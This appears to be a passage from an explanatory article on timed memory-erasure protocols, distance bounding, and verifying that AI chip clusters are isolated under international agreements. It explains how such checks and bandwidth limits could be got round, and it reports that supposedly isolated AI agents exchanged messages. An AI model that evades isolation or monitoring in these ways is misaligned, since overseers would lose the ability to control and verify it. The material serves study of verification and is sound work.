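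This argument doesn't depend on precise timing or a hard mathematical problem. It assumes that nobody has added memory to the device, and that a small read-only memory holds the instructions for receiving and returning the data. The device must also maintain "complete radio silence", as Perito and Tsudik call it, towards everyone except the verifier. Otherwise the malware could forward the random bits to a laptop next door, stay in the device's memory, and fetch the bits back when the verifier asks for them. A verifier could enforce the silence by jamming radio signals or putting the device in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks them, but Bursuc and colleagues consider this cumbersome.

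### Replacing radio silence with a deadline

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), by Rolando Trujillo-Rasua, combined proofs of erasure with distance bounding. Its security proof treated messages as abstract symbols, so it could not measure how likely cheating was to succeed. Bursuc, Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues later found a weakness that this kind of proof had not revealed. Malware could free memory during the check by discarding data it could no longer need for the remaining questions.

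Their own simplest protocol also starts by filling the memory with random data. The verifier then asks for one randomly chosen block at a time, in many timed rounds. Looking up a stored block is quick, so the deadline can be short. If malware occupies a fraction f of the memory, about that fraction of the blocks is missing, and the chance of passing r rounds is roughly

(1 − f)ʳ

For example, if a device has 100 kilobytes of memory and the malware takes up 6, the chance that the malware escapes detection is 0.94 in each round and just under one in a thousand after 112 rounds. Malware of 1 kilobyte would take 688 rounds to detect with the same confidence. The test therefore cannot show that the memory is completely clean, only that any malware left in it is probably smaller than a certain size.

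The security proof allows for a helper with unlimited memory and computing power. The helper knows all the random data and may refill the device's memory before every round, but it cannot act between a question and the answer. Refilling the memory doesn't help, because the verifier chooses each question independently of the earlier ones, so the contents that give the best chance in one round also give the best chance in the next.

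The proof thus rules out help with the answers while allowing almost unlimited contact. A successful check shows that the device no longer holds most of its old data, but the data may still exist, because the device could have used that contact to send a copy elsewhere before the check began.

Sending enough random data to fill the memory takes time, so Bursuc and colleagues also designed a protocol that starts from a short seed. The device uses a hash function to calculate the blocks, each of which depends on earlier ones. A device that has discarded a block can recalculate it, but the dependencies are arranged so that this often takes a long chain of hashes. The deadline must be too short for either that calculation or a message to the helper. The security proof for this protocol relies on the random-oracle model, which the proof for the simpler protocol doesn't need.

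Instead of radio silence, these protocols assume that every helper is far away, so a small computer hidden in the same case would defeat them. The device has no secret key, so the verifier needs another way to know which device is answering, such as looking at it. Whole blocks also take longer to send than the single bits used in most distance-bounding protocols. Bursuc and colleagues cite research showing that devices can exchange longer messages quickly enough, but that result depends on attackers using off-the-shelf hardware, which is a weaker basis for security than the speed of light.

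In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) timed seven protocols on three cheap microcontrollers, each connected by Bluetooth to a laptop about a metre away. They used 71 rounds, enough to give 99.9% confidence that 90% of the chosen memory had been erased. The fastest protocol that works even if the device has a distant helper took about 7 seconds on each device, while the fastest one that assumes the device is isolated took 3 seconds or less. They erased only 2 to 8 kilobytes and say their programs would need adapting for real use.

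The experiment shows that cheap devices can run the protocols, but its timing was far too slow to exclude a distant helper. In one protocol, the 71 rounds took about 4.7 seconds on two of the devices and 6.6 on the third, or roughly 66 to 93 milliseconds per round. A round trip of 93 milliseconds shows only that the responder is within 14,000 km, which is more than the Earth's diameter. Gil-Pons and colleagues were measuring performance and didn't test an attack. To exclude helpers outside the building, the verifier would need a much faster connection than their Bluetooth link.

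### Cutting off an AI cluster

If governments agreed to limit large AI training runs, they would want to know whether a cluster of AI chips was secretly working with chips elsewhere. Timed questions are poorly suited to checking this. Suppose a language model takes 20 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A helper with a much faster model could be almost 3,000 km away, because most of the 20 milliseconds would be left for messages to travel. A timed memory check could use shorter deadlines, but a large data centre may contain thousands of other chips and disks within 150 metres. If the deadline allowed even one extra microsecond, any of them could help.

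Contact is also the bigger concern here, because clusters can cooperate on a training run without answering anyone's questions quickly. Proposals for verifying agreements on AI therefore focus on the connections between chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the updates that chips exchange when they train a model together.

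Suppose the outside link carries 10 megabits per second. At 20 bits per token, it can carry half a million tokens per second. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of updates takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that over the link would take 44 hours, while chips in an ordinary training run exchange updates thousands of times a day.

The limit becomes less effective if developers find ways to train with fewer or smaller updates. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would reduce the 44 hours to 27 minutes. Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites, among the main difficulties for verification. A slow link also doesn't isolate the machine, because it could still carry the complete model out of the building in 44 hours and a password or a short instruction in a fraction of a second.

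Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but wouldn't have to see the owner's code. They could also count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a way to examine the traffic itself. Network taps vetted by both sides would intercept the data passing between chips and check whether it matches the owner's declared work. Other sensors would measure things like power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews, protection for whistleblowers and national intelligence, partly because these need little new technology. They expect cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers improve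 them substantially. Suitable taps may not exist yet, and nobody knows how to prove from the intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

A tap can only monitor the cable it is attached to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt, record or block it. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the chip.

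This approach addresses contact directly, because the chip has no other way to communicate. But the enclosure would have to withstand attacks by governments, and every party would have to trust the factories that made it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions may have to compromise on security.

Separation can also fail when all the hardware works as intended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages. No timing bound addresses this kind of failure in ordinary separation.

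Delay measurements could still support these methods. If the guarantee processors timed exchanges with each other and authenticated them with their keys, a round trip of 100 nanoseconds would show that two enclosures were within 15 metres of each other. Inspectors could use this to confirm that all 128 chips in a group are in the same room, but the test would not detect an additional, undeclared chip.

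Delaying every outgoing message by ten seconds would disrupt a training run that exchanges updates every few seconds, but would hardly affect one that exchanges them once an hour. The model's users would also have to wait for every answer. A bandwidth limit causes users less trouble and restricts both kinds of training.

Timing could also reveal changes to a cable. An extra metre of fibre adds about 10 nanoseconds to a round trip, and an extra network switch usually adds hundreds. An inspector who had recorded the original delay could notice either, unless somebody shortened the cable to compensate. But a passive splitter, which diverts some of the light in a fibre to a second cable, adds almost no delay, so the inspector would still have to look at the cables.
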